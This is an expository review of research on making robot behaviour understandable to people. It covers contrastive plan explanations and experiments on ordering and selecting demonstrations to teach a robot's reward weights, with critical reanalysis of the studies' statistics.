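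The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper's discussion describes people with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not the same as probabilities. If 68% of answers are right, the odds are about 2 to 1, and multiplying them by 3.8 brings the share of right answers to 89%. The paper's statistical model implies these probabilities of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

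| | Robot's weights matched the prices | Robot's weights did not match |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 44% |
| Explanation | 89% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people noticed less than half the time that a plan did not suit them. Their confidence averaged around 2.8 out of 4 whether or not the robot's weights matched their prices. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points. Sukkerd and colleagues also combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 to 4, which rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized it in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points, so the added confidence was mostly justified.

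This is good evidence that the explanations help people judge a plan, but it is less clear which part helped. Suppose a user in the worked example prices a minute at $1, a collision at $10 and a semi-private area at $2. The corridor then costs the user $14 and the storeroom $13, so the robot's plan is not the best. Someone who sees the storeroom route in the explanation can work this out with a calculator, while someone without the explanation has to find the route on the map first. The study had no group that saw the alternatives without the sentences explaining the tradeoffs, so the list of alternatives may account for most of the benefit.

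The list can also mislead. The program uses the robot's weights to choose the alternatives, so it may leave out the route that would suit the user best. A user who finds every listed alternative worse than the robot's plan may wrongly conclude that the plan is the best one. This might partly explain why people who were given explanations still missed about a quarter of the unsuitable plans.

Judging whether a plan fits one's priorities is also different from predicting what a robot will do next. A participant could answer every question correctly by comparing prices, without any idea of the robot's weights. The robot used the participant's prices in some scenarios and random weights in others, so there was often no single reward to learn. The explanations contain information that would help with prediction, as the limits on the collision penalty show, but Sukkerd and colleagues did not test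 whether people use it to predict what the robot will do.

### Plans built from a person's own question

People surprised by a plan often have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) asked 15 people what they wanted to know about plans in three settings. The participants asked 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". The researchers classed about 90% of all the questions as asking why the plan was one way rather than another. In the largest group, of 75 questions, participants wanted to know why the plan included some action instead of leaving it out.

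Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by "model restriction". The program turns the question into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem, so every plan for the restricted problem is also valid for the original. The same planner solves the restricted problem, and the user sees the new plan beside the original with the differences highlighted. The user can accept either plan or ask another question, which adds another constraint.

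In the example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets to their shelves. In the original plan, Jerry delivers both in about 20 minutes. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why he doesn't pick it up. The program creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded this pallet", which only that action can make true, and adds it to the planner's goals. The planner then has to find a plan in which Tom loads the pallet. That plan takes 23.5 minutes, so the answer is that having Tom load the pallet would take longer.

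A planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user had in mind. When the question was why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner sent Tom to prepare it and then continued with the original plan. The new plan took 3 minutes longer, and preparing the shelf contributed nothing to the deliveries. Krarup and colleagues sketch a stricter constraint that makes the requested action contribute to a goal. They also point out that the user may have a reason for the action that the goals don't capture.

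The journal version of *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions* reports that the added constraints increased planning time by a median of under 4 seconds for every problem tested, but in 86 of 840 cases the planner found no plan in the time allowed. Although the researchers generated the test questions at random, for many of the harder problems the added constraint led to a better plan than the original, because the planner had not found the best plan the first time.

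The researchers also asked 20 people to explore the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. Ten saw the two plans with differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a comparison of 20 people, so the analysis probably treated each person's ratings as independent. Both groups asked their own questions, and nobody had to predict a plan, so the study can't show whether choosing the alternative helps people understand the planner.

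### Why the alternative is worse

A comparison can show that a user's alternative takes 3.5 minutes longer without showing why. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) look for the cause by removing details from the planning problem until the two plans are as close in quality as possible. For example, a delivery might take longer with truck 2 than with truck 1. If the difference disappears when the program ignores a bridge's weight limit, that limit is a cause of the delay.

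Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) tested whether people explain plans this way in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*. They asked 20 people to explain why a constraint had made a plan worse or impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause, such as meat that would spoil on the longer route, instead of only describing the difference. The researchers identified 265 details that participants blamed for the difference. Removing the detail eliminated the difference in 60% of cases, but for 48 details it had no effect. In a satellite task, for example, participants blamed the time needed to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite could switch it on during another activity.

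These causes complement the tradeoffs in Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations. An explanation such as "The storeroom is faster but riskier" is easier to apply elsewhere if the user also learns that boxes on the floor cause the risk. The user can then expect the robot to use the storeroom once someone has cleared it. But these causes are facts about the surroundings, so the user can't learn from them how many minutes the robot would give up to avoid a collision.

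### Explanations worded by language models

Sentence templates are reliable but rigid, and several recent systems use language models to word the explanations instead. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a system that adapts its explanations of task plans to the reader. An AI expert gets the technical details, a specialist in finance or administration gets costs and broad risks, and a layperson gets analogies and simple terms.

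Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested whether conversation helps. Their system explains conflicts among goals. In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. The program finds the smallest sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together, and the smallest sets the parent could drop to resolve every conflict. These results hold for all possible plans, whereas a single alternative plan may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the user's question. Language models translate the user's questions for the program and put its answers into words, but they don't work out the conflicts.

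In the experiment, 131 people had 15 minutes to choose from 19 activities that had 224 conflicts among them. Only the participants could see how many points each activity was worth. One group picked questions from a fixed list and received template answers. The other group could type questions freely or click on ones that a language model suggested.

| | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
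|---|---|---|
| Average points, out of a possible 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

People rated the language model's explanations as significantly more helpful, but they did not make significantly better plans with them. Those who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, though they may have been more motivated. The researchers checked 100 of the typed or suggested questions, and the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether the model's summaries of the conflicts were accurate. A fluent summary that left out one of the losses could give people a false idea of the tradeoff.

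Language models can also use tradeoffs to learn about the user. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a travel planner looks for conditions a traveler would relax in return for something else. It shows the traveler up to five pairs of plans and records what it learns as an exception to the original request. For instance, a traveler who asked for a hotel under $150 might accept one under $180 if it were close to the station. The planner infers the traveler's priorities from their judgments of these pairs, much as a person infers a robot's reward from the robot's choices.

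### Who should choose the alternative

When people ask their own questions, the explanation can address what puzzles them. Someone who wonders why Tom left the pallet behind may learn little from a list of faster or safer plans in which Tom still leaves it behind. People's questions can also point to a preference that the designers left out or a plan that the planner missed.

But people have to know what to ask. In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that laypeople often struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so they added suggested questions. These accounted for 62% of the questions people asked the language model. A user's alternative may also reveal little about the robot's priorities. In the worked example, someone who asks about the workshop will learn that it is slower and riskier, which is a reason to avoid it under any weights.

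When the program chooses, it covers every objective and leaves out alternatives like the workshop. This matters most for people who don't suspect anything is wrong, such as the participants who confidently approved routes that didn't suit them. However, the program has no information about what the user already understands, so it may present three comparisons on tradeoffs that are obvious to the user and never reach the one that isn't. With ten objectives, it could produce ten comparisons, probably more than most people would read.

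The two approaches can work together. Sukkerd and colleagues note that the user could set the target for an objective. Someone in a hurry could ask whether the robot can arrive within 8 minutes, and the program would find the best route that does, which goes through the storeroom. Krarup and colleagues' method can produce a similarly useful comparison from a vague question. If a user asks why the robot takes the corridor, the planner looks for the best route that avoids it and finds the one through the lobby, which scores only one point worse. The user doesn't need to know about the lobby beforehand, and can learn from the comparison that the robot won't take 3 extra minutes to avoid disturbing people.

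## Ordering examples from simple to complex

No single run shows how the delivery robot weighs mud, recharging and steps, so a teacher needs several demonstrations and has to decide which to show first. The order makes no difference to an ideal IRL learner, but teachers of people usually start with something easy. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that also starts with easy robot demonstrations, and two experiments that tested whether this helps.

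### Scaffolding and the zone of proximal development

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, used the word "scaffolding" for the help an adult gives a child with a task the child couldn't manage alone. The adult takes over the parts that are still too hard, and the child concentrates on the rest. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, stresses that scaffolding should improve the child's understanding as well as get the task done, so the child should need less help over time.

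Stone lists the six kinds of help in the original paper: getting the child interested, reducing the number of things the child has to control, keeping the goal in view, highlighting the features that matter, limiting frustration and demonstrating a good solution. A lesson made of robot runs already provides demonstrations. Its designer can also limit what varies between runs and make the important features stand out.

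Psychologists later linked scaffolding to an older idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, the zone of proximal development, which is the range of tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. Lee mentions that the language app Duolingo targets this zone with questions that a user has an 81% chance of answering correctly. With the delivery robot, a small mud patch might be in the zone for a beginner. Someone who already knows that the robot avoids small patches would find it too easy and might be ready for a wider one.

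Support can also make a lesson too easy. Brian Reiser, a learning scientist at Northwestern University, addressed this problem in *Why Scaffolding Should Sometimes Make Tasks More Difficult for Learners* (2002). Lee draws on Reiser's work to recommend that teachers add structure to simplify complex problems, but also sometimes challenge learners with something that conflicts with their beliefs. The run through the wider mud patch challenges a learner who has concluded from small patches that the robot always avoids mud.

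The evidence for scaffolding is weaker than its popularity suggests. Stone describes a 1978 experiment in which 32 three-year-olds learned to build a block tower. Children whose adult tutor gave more explicit help after a failure and less after a success did best when they later built the tower alone. But each of the four groups had only eight children. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and could not reproduce the benefit. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the replication tested 285 children, and the other three groups performed much as they had in 1978. The original result may therefore have come from eight unusually active children.

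Other studies did find a benefit. In one that Stone reviews, 64 third-graders learned about a balance scale, and those who got help based on how they were doing learned faster and remembered more. All of these experiments tested adjusting help to a child's success, and none compared different orders of the same examples, so they can't settle whether a lesson about a robot should go from easy to hard.

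### Starting with the runs that reveal least

To order demonstrations, a program needs a measure of how hard each one is. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses BEC area. The researchers assumed that a demonstration with a large area, which reveals little about the reward, would take people little effort to understand.

The program builds a lesson as follows:

1. It uses SCOT to find a small set of runs that together cover every constraint, and saves these for the end of the lesson.
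2. If the lesson has room for more, it sorts all possible runs by BEC area. The delivery game has 25,600 of them, which differ in the positions of the robot, the package, the mud and other objects.
3. It divides the runs into clusters with similar areas, making twice as many clusters as there are places left in the lesson.
4. It draws candidates from every other cluster, so that consecutive runs differ clearly in how much they reveal. With three places left, it makes six clusters and shows one run each of low, medium and high information.
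5. It picks the candidate from each cluster that looks best by the visual criteria described below, and puts the runs in order from the largest area to the smallest.

A short lesson for the delivery robot, ordered by area alone, could look like this:

| What the robot does | Share of possible weights that fit this run |
|---|---|
| Drives straight across dry ground | 50% |
| Drives through a wider mud patch to save four steps | 46% |
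| Takes a two-step detour around a small mud patch | 7.4% |
| Takes a two-step detour around mud, then another to recharge | 2.3% |

The last run is the most informative because it limits the weights of both mud and recharging. It is also the hardest for a viewer to understand, because they have to notice two detours and work out the reason for each.

### Teaching one tradeoff at a time

A lesson can also start with few features and add more later, which Lee and colleagues call feature scaffolding. Their program "masks" a feature by removing every run that reveals anything about its weight. Since only the ratios between weights matter, at least two features have to remain. The delivery lesson therefore starts with mud and steps, moves on to recharging and steps, and ends with all three.

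To decide what to mask first, the program lists every constraint that the robot's runs could produce and counts how many involve each feature. It first masks the feature that appears in the fewest constraints. A feature that appears in many, such as steps in the delivery game, is useful early on because learners can compare the other features with it.

A lesson of this kind could begin with the detour around the small mud patch and the drive through the wider one, which together show that mud is as bad as two to four steps. Two recharging runs could follow. In one, the robot goes two steps out of its way to recharge, and in the other, it ignores a station that would add four steps. In a fifth run, the robot chooses between two equally long routes, one dry and the other with both a mud patch and a recharging station. It takes the muddy route because recharging adds 3.5 points and the mud subtracts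 only 3.

Even an ideal IRL learner couldn't have predicted the fifth run from the first four. Given those four runs, mud could still be as bad as four steps and recharging worth only two. The fifth run shows that the reward for recharging is at least as large as the penalty for mud, which rules out half of the remaining weights.

Reiser and Tabak (2013), in *Scaffolding*, use the example of learning to ride a bicycle to explain why it helps to keep a task whole. A child could practice balancing, pedaling and steering separately, but might then find it hard to combine them. With training wheels, the child rides from the start and doesn't have to worry about balance until someone raises the wheels. Feature masking is more like training wheels than like separate exercises, because every run is a complete delivery. But the learner still has to combine the tradeoffs at the end, and the first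 four runs give no practice in doing so. When Lee and colleagues tested feature masking in 2022, it had no measurable effect on learning.

### Keeping the maps simple and similar

Two runs with the same BEC area can look very different. One map might contain a single mud patch and another six, five of them nowhere near the robot's path. The extra patches don't affect what an ideal IRL learner infers, but a person might look for a reason for them. Lee cites psychological research showing that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, and that explanations can do harm when they suggest patterns that aren't there.

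The program therefore looks for runs that resemble the previous one. It describes each map as a string of zeros and ones, with each position standing for one visible feature in one place, such as mud on a particular square. It then counts the changes needed to turn one string into the other and keeps the candidates that need the fewest. Among these it chooses the simplest map, using a measure that the designers define for each game. In the delivery game, the simplest map has the least mud.

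A lesson built this way could use three nearly identical maps. The first has no mud, and the robot drives straight to its destination. The second has one mud patch on the direct route, and the robot takes a two-step detour. On the third, another patch beside the first makes the detour four steps long, and the robot drives through the mud. Each map differs from the last by a single patch, so a viewer can easily see what made the robot change its behavior. Here a program carries out the contrast step of variation theory.

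### Two experiments with 162 people

The researchers tested area ordering and the visual criteria in two online experiments, with 54 people in the first and 108 in the second. Everyone played three grid games. In one, the robot earned 26 points for a delivery and lost 3 for entering mud and 1 for each action. In another, the robot could go to either of two goals with different rewards. In the third, it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the points lost on each later step. The robot could also quit any game by choosing the exit action.

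In each game, participants watched the robot's runs and then traced its best path through six new maps, two easy, two medium and two hard. The researchers used BEC area to set the difficulty. If a path is optimal under many different rewards, a person can predict it with only a rough idea of the weights. BEC area predicted difficulty well. Across both experiments, people got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. They were also less confident about the harder tests.

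BEC area was much less useful for choosing what to show. In the first experiment, three groups of 18 people saw the same number of runs, two or three per game. One group saw runs with little information, one saw runs with a medium amount, and one saw SCOT's choices, which contain the most. Their average scores were 67%, 65% and 61%, differences small enough to be due to chance (p = .30). This is evidence against a large benefit from the most informative runs, but it doesn't show that they harmed learning. People also rated the runs as significantly less informative the more information they contained.

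In the second experiment, everyone saw five runs per game. One group saw them from easy to hard, and another saw the same runs from hard to easy. A third group, labeled "no scaffolding", saw only highly informative runs. These runs differed from those the other two groups saw, so the third group does not test random order.

Overall, the three groups did equally well (p = .98). The easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy groups scored the same on the easy tests (89%) and the medium tests (69%). The group that saw only highly informative runs scored lower on these (85% and 62%) but higher on the hard tests, with 46% compared with 34% for the easy-to-hard group. That difference was only just significant (p = .05). When Lee later analyzed the games separately, it was significant only in the skateboard game, where the scores were 61% and 39%.

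The researchers also varied the appearance of the maps. Half the people in each group saw maps that were as simple and as similar to one another as possible, while the other half saw cluttered, dissimilar ones. This made no significant difference on easy or medium tests. On the hard tests, people who had seen the simple, similar maps scored 45% and the others 31% (p < .001). Again, the effect was significant only in the skateboard game, where the scores were 62% and 33%. A skateboard is worth fetching only if the rest of the trip is long enough, so seeing two nearly identical maps with different outcomes may help a lot in this game.

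This is the most encouraging result for the program, but the comparison group saw maps that the researchers had chosen to be confusing, so the benefit over an ordinary selection is probably smaller. The experiment also changed simplicity and similarity together, so it is unclear which helped.

The people who saw the simple, similar maps also reported more mental effort and more puzzlement. One wondered why the robot had quit on one map and finished the job on the next, "even though it was the same". The maps were different, but participants couldn't go back to earlier runs, and some missed the change. In later studies, Lee let people rewatch the runs. Showing the two maps side by side would probably have helped too.

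### Why the order made no difference

The fairest test of ordering compares the easy-to-hard order with the hard-to-easy order, because both groups saw the same runs. The two groups did equally well, and Lee suspects this is because neither order was really what its name suggests. The program scored each run as if the learner knew nothing yet, but from the second run onward the learner knows something.

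In the four-run lesson ordered by area, an ideal IRL learner can rule out half of the possible weights after seeing the robot cross dry ground. The run through the wider mud patch reduces the remaining share only from 50% to 46%, and the detour around the small patch then cuts it to 3.5%. If the teacher swaps the two mud runs, the share falls more gradually, from 50% to 7.4% and then to 3.5%. The swapped order also makes more sense to a person, because someone who first sees the robot drive through mud may conclude that mud doesn't matter and have to unlearn this on the next run.

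SCOT's runs caused similar problems. A run with a large area can still supply the tightest version of a constraint. If the program showed that run early because of its area, a later run might add nothing new. The researchers avoided this by keeping SCOT's runs together at the end. They also selected the final lessons by hand, partly to keep exits, which were harder than their BEC area suggested, from appearing too early. The participants therefore saw better lessons than the program would have produced alone, but the easy-to-hard order still didn't help.

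BEC area could measure the difficulty of tests well and still fail as a guide to teaching. The difficulty of a test depends on how many different beliefs would lead to the right answer, and a large area means that many would. But a lesson has to change the beliefs that a particular learner has, and the area of a single run can't show whether the run will do that.

Another possible explanation is that people learned partly by copying. The group that saw only highly informative runs did best on hard tests, and the groups that saw a mixture tended to do better on the other tests. The hard tests resembled the highly informative runs, so people may have recognized familiar situations without understanding the weights any better. If so, the mix of examples would matter more than their order.

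The lessons may also have been too short for order to matter. Five runs contained everything an ideal IRL learner needed, but people reason approximately and often benefit from examples that repeat a point. No group averaged more than 50% on the hard tests. Testing began only after the last run, so anyone confused by a hard first example had four more runs to make sense of it.

The results don't rule out a helpful easy-to-hard order, but they make it doubtful that one order could suit everyone. A learner who expects the robot to ignore mud will find the run through the wider patch easy and the small detour surprising, while a learner who expects it to always avoid mud will find the opposite.

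## Choosing examples that contradict what the learner expects

A run has the same BEC area whether the learner expects the delivery robot to avoid all mud or to ignore it. In 2022, Lee and colleagues therefore gave their program a model of the learner's current beliefs and had it choose runs that differ from what the learner would expect.

### From beliefs to expected paths

The program represents the learner's beliefs as a region on the sphere of possible weights. At the start, this is the half of the sphere where steps have a negative weight, because the researchers assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient. The program then builds the lesson one run at a time:

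1. It samples a number of weights from the region. Each sample is a reward function that the learner might have in mind.
2. For every run the robot could show, it plans the path that a robot with each sampled reward would take from the same starting point. A learner who believed in that reward would expect that path.
3. It compares each expected path with the robot's real one. If the two differ, it turns the difference into a constraint, w·(μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0.
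4. It collects the constraints for each run and calculates how much of the region would remain. The run's information gain is the area before the run divided by the area after it.
5. It adds the run with the largest gain to the lesson, shrinks the region accordingly and draws new samples. It stops when no remaining run has a gain above 1.

The inequality has the same form as in standard IRL, but the alternative path now comes from a belief instead of a single changed action. That path makes sense from beginning to end because it is the best one under some reward.

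Suppose the learner has seen the robot take a two-step detour around the small mud patch. The program might sample four beliefs, in which mud is as bad as 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 10 steps. It then considers a map with a wider patch, where the detour adds four steps and the robot drives through the mud. A learner who held either of the two lower values would expect this, so those beliefs produce no constraint. A learner who held either of the two higher values would expect the detour. Comparing that detour with the robot's direct path gives an upper limit of four steps, which rules out both higher values.

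A learner who thought that mud was exactly as bad as four steps would consider both routes equally good. According to *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), a workshop paper written before the experiment, the program assumes that such a learner expects whichever of the tied routes scores better under the robot's true reward, so that it doesn't rely on a surprise that may not happen.

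This planning takes a lot of computation. The earlier version of the delivery game had 25,600 possible runs, so choosing one example could require 640,000 plans even with only 25 sampled beliefs. The workshop paper notes that larger or continuous environments may need a more sophisticated way to find candidate runs.

The program also builds the whole lesson without feedback from the learner. It assumes that the learner draws every available conclusion from each run and forgets nothing. If someone misses the point of the first run, the program will choose the second to contradict expectations they don't have.

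### What to show after the first detour

Lee and colleagues use the wider mud patch as their example of a good second demonstration. The table applies their formula to this run and three others, for a learner who has seen only the small detour and knows that steps are penalized. This learner has already narrowed the possible rewards to 7.4% of the sphere.

| Candidate for the second run | Beliefs that predict a different path | New constraint | Share of the sphere left | Gain |
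|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small patch again | 0% | None | 7.4% | 1.0 |
| Drives through mud to save six steps | 36% | Mud costs at most 6 steps | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Drives through mud to save four steps | 53% | Mud costs at most 4 steps | 3.5% | 2.1 |
| Takes a two-step detour to recharge | 69% | Recharging is worth at least 2 steps | 2.3% | 3.3 |

The repeat has a gain of 1, which means no gain, whereas the earlier method wrongly rated a repeat as highly as the first showing. The program also orders the two mud runs correctly. Before the learner has seen anything, the small detour has a gain of 6.8 and the run through the wider patch has a gain of only 1.1, so the detour comes first. Ordering by area had put the wider patch first.

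However, the program would choose the recharging run over the wider patch. The learner has no information about recharging, and half of the remaining weights treat it as a penalty, so most of them predict that the robot will ignore the station. The program would therefore move on to recharging before it had finished teaching the learner about mud. It would show the wider patch next only if it also used feature masking, which holds back runs about recharging until the program has finished with mud.

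Masking matters even more for the first run. On a map with a small mud patch and a nearby station, a single run in which the robot detours for each reduces the region from 50% of the sphere to 2.3%, a gain of 22. Without masking, the program would choose this run over the simple mud detour. It always takes the largest available gain, so it tends to put the most demanding runs first, although Lee and colleagues wanted lessons that become gradually harder.

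The workshop paper defined gain as the difference between the two areas, and the published method uses their ratio. In his thesis, Lee explains that the difference undervalues a run that shortens a long, narrow region, because little area disappears even though the learner finds out a lot about one weight. The same run has the highest gain under either measure, because all the candidates start from the same region and the gain is highest for the one that leaves the smallest area. The choice of measure matters only when the program looks for a run with some fraction of the maximum gain, as it did for one group in the experiment.

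### Predicting how hard a test will be

The same model can estimate how difficult a test is for a particular learner. The program finds the set of weights under which the robot's path would be optimal, then measures how much of the learner's region lies inside that set. A large overlap means most of the learner's possible beliefs lead to the right answer, so difficulty is 1 divided by the area of the overlap.

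Here are the shares of two learners' beliefs that would give the right answer on the two mud maps:

| What the learner knows | Small patch, two-step detour | Wider patch, four-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| Mud and steps are penalized, and recharging is rewarded | 30% | 84% |
| Steps are penalized, and the robot went around the small patch | 100% | 47% |

Measured by BEC area, the wider patch is the easier test for every learner, because far more of the sphere is compatible with driving through it than with taking the small detour. That is correct for the learner in the top row but wrong for the one in the bottom row.

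The 47% is closely related to the gain of 2.1 in the earlier table. If a run would rule out 53% of a learner's beliefs, the other 47% predict it correctly, and 1 divided by 0.47 is 2.1. A run that would teach this learner a lot is therefore one they would probably get wrong in a test.

Lee and colleagues used this measure to choose the tests for their experiment. They calculated the overlap for every possible run, sorted the runs into five clusters, and took easy, medium and hard tests from the first, third and fifth. Participants predicted the optimal path in 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium and 40% of the hard, and all three differences were significant. They were also less confident about harder tests (correlation −0.36).

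These results support the ranking but not its adaptation to individuals, because the researchers used the same belief model for everyone, whichever lesson a participant had seen. That model assumed a learner who knows only whether each weight is positive or negative. In the 2021 experiments, plain BEC area had separated easy, medium and hard tests about as well. One of the three games was different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, and nobody has reported comparing the two measures on the same tests.

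### An experiment with four kinds of lesson

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and randomly assigned 54 to each of four groups. Two groups saw runs chosen by the belief-based method, and the other two saw runs chosen by the earlier method, which orders them by BEC area. Within each pair, only one group's lessons used feature masking.

All participants played the delivery game, the skateboard game and a new game in which two kinds of tile carried different penalties. They watched five runs in the delivery and tile games and seven in the skateboard game, and could rewatch them as often as they liked. In all four groups, the program favored simple maps that resembled the previous one. Participants then took six tests in each game, two at each level of difficulty, and an answer counted as correct only if the path was optimal.

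| | Belief-based selection | Area-based selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 83% | 90% | .002 |
| Hard tests | 44% | 37% | .048 |

The gain on hard tests and the loss on easy ones roughly cancelled out, and belief-based selection had no significant effect overall (p = .49). People rated the belief-based lessons as significantly more effortful, watched each run slightly more often (1.23 times compared with 1.15) and took about 18% longer on each test. They did not rate the runs as significantly more informative.

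The improvement on hard tests is fragile. Lee and colleagues removed four participants with extremely low test scores, and the group sizes they report (108 and 104) show that all four had seen belief-based lessons. If those four had failed every hard test, including them would reduce the 44% to about 42%. The original difference was only just significant, so it might no longer be significant with them included. The loss on easy tests would be at least as large as reported.

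The improvement also comes from a single game. When Lee analyzed the games separately in the thesis, test scores differed significantly only in the skateboard game. There, people given belief-based lessons did better than the others on hard tests (49% correct, compared with 27%) but worse on easy ones (59%, compared with 77%). The averages over all three games imply that both groups scored about 42% on hard tests in the mud and tile games, so belief-based selection seems to have made no difference to those scores.

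Lee suggests that even the skateboard result may not reflect better understanding. A learner who had narrowed down the weights enough to pass the hard tests should have found the easy ones simple. People may instead have remembered the later runs, which resembled the hard tests, and copied them. For example, someone who concluded that the robot always fetches the skateboard would be right on maps where a long detour to it is worthwhile, but wrong on maps where the detour obviously isn't.

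### Which lessons caused the loss on easy tests

The averages for belief-based selection combine two groups with very different results.

| Selection | Feature masking | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests | Median effort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area-based | No | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |
| Area-based | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
| Belief-based | No | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
| Belief-based | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |

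On easy tests, the belief-based group without masking scored significantly lower than the other three groups, though it reported no more effort than the groups with area-based lessons. The belief-based group with masking did as well as any other on those tests but rated its lessons as significantly more demanding than every other group did. Lee and colleagues note that the lower easy-test scores and the greater effort both agree with their overall results for belief-based selection, but the two effects occurred in different groups.

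Most of the loss comes from the group without masking in the skateboard game. People with belief-based lessons averaged 59% on easy skateboard tests and 83% on easy tests overall, so they must have averaged about 95% in the delivery and tile games, and neither group can have done much worse than that. The group without masking averaged 75% overall, so it can't have got more than about half of the easy skateboard tests right. The group with masking must have got at least 70% of them right.

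Belief-based selection may work if the lesson covers one tradeoff at a time, and the largest-step-first problem would explain why. All four groups saw the same number of runs in each game, and by the end the lessons had narrowed the weights to a region of the same size. The groups therefore differed in when and in what form they received the information, not in how much they received. Without masking, the program could begin with a run that involved every feature. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few runs differed too much from what people expected. *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) recommends runs that contradict the learner's expectations "just enough".

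But the two groups differed in more than masking. Without masking, the belief-based program needed fewer runs to convey everything, so in the delivery and skateboard games the researchers had it choose runs with 70% of the maximum gain to give every group the same number of runs. With masking, it always chose the allowed run with the largest gain. The loss occurred in the skateboard game, one of the two games where the groups' runs were chosen by different rules.

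If the loss came from steps that were too large, the 70% rule should have reduced it by making them smaller. But the steps may still have been too large. In the delivery example, 70% of the maximum gain is about 15, more than twice the gain of the simple mud detour. The rule also changed which maps people saw, and a less informative run isn't necessarily easier to understand. A poorly chosen skateboard map could have misled people whatever its gain. The delivery game used the same rule without a comparable loss, so the rule isn't harmful in every game, but it may still have been harmful in the skateboard game.

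The separate test of masking is also inconclusive. Masking had no significant effect on scores overall (p = .18), and its effect did not differ significantly between easy, medium and hard tests (p = .18). Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for masking to help. But both analyses average over the two selection methods, which can hide a large benefit under one of them. On easy tests, scores with masking were 16 points higher under belief-based selection and 3 points lower under area-based selection. The researchers don't report a test of whether masking's effect at each level of difficulty depended on the selection method.

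The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the belief-based lessons without masking left people worse at easy predictions, at least in the skateboard game. It does not show whether masking, the 70% rule or the particular maps made the difference. The group with both belief-based selection and masking had the best overall score, 68%, but this was only one or two points above the area-based groups, and the four groups' overall scores did not differ significantly (p = .12). Anyone who chose the combination for its results would be relying on a difference that could easily be due to chance, and would be asking learners to work harder.

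Other researchers could investigate some of this without new participants, because the data and code are public in the online repositories of SUCCESS-MURI, the research project behind the study. They could analyze the skateboard game by group to see how large the loss was and which easy maps people got wrong. But to separate masking from the 70% rule, they would have to run the experiment again with the same rule for both groups, even if one lesson ended up shorter.

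Lee and colleagues concluded that the lessons had perhaps moved too quickly past the early concepts, and designed new ones in which each run adds a single constraint. This conclusion assumes that the easy tests covered what people had learned first, but the researchers had chosen those tests by overlap, not by their place in the lesson. In their later experiment, even the lessons fixed in advance used belief-based selection, so the experiment compared ways of testing and correcting learners and did not retest the selection method.

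## Tracking what the learner believes

The 2022 program cut down its region of possible beliefs after every run, as if the learner had drawn every available conclusion. A single test answer can show that the learner didn't. Suppose the delivery robot drives through the wider mud patch, and the program records that the penalty for mud is at most four steps. On a similar map, the learner then predicts a four-step detour, which makes sense only if they think the penalty is at least four steps. Only a penalty of exactly four steps satisfies both inequalities.

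In *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2023) replaced the region with a set of probabilities, partly because inequalities alone can't handle such contradictions. They also argued that people reason approximately and so are unlikely to rule out a reward completely after one run.

### A cloud of candidate rewards

The new belief model is a particle filter, a method engineers use to track things they can't observe directly, such as a robot's position. Each "particle" is one set of reward weights the learner might believe in, and has a number for how strong that belief is. Lee and colleagues call this number the particle's weight, but "probability" avoids confusion with the reward weights.

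The particles form a cloud on the sphere of possible rewards. The cloud first covers the same half of the sphere as the 2022 program's region, then gathers around the robot's true weights if the lesson works.

Both demonstrations and wrong answers change the probabilities. A demonstration can yield several constraints, as in the 2022 method. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that reuses the filter, calls these "expected" constraints, because they describe what the learner should have concluded. A wrong answer yields one constraint, which describes what the learner seems to believe. The program assumes that the learner preferred the path they drew to the robot's path:

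w·(μ_answer − μ_robot) ≥ 0

The earlier model deleted every belief that broke a constraint. The filter multiplies each particle's probability by a likelihood instead:

- 1, if μ·x ≥ 0
- e^(κ μ·x), if μ·x < 0

Here x is the particle's reward weights, and μ is the constraint's difference in feature counts, scaled to length one. The product μ·x is positive for beliefs that satisfy the constraint and becomes more negative the further a belief lies on the wrong side. The exponential part comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions on a sphere.

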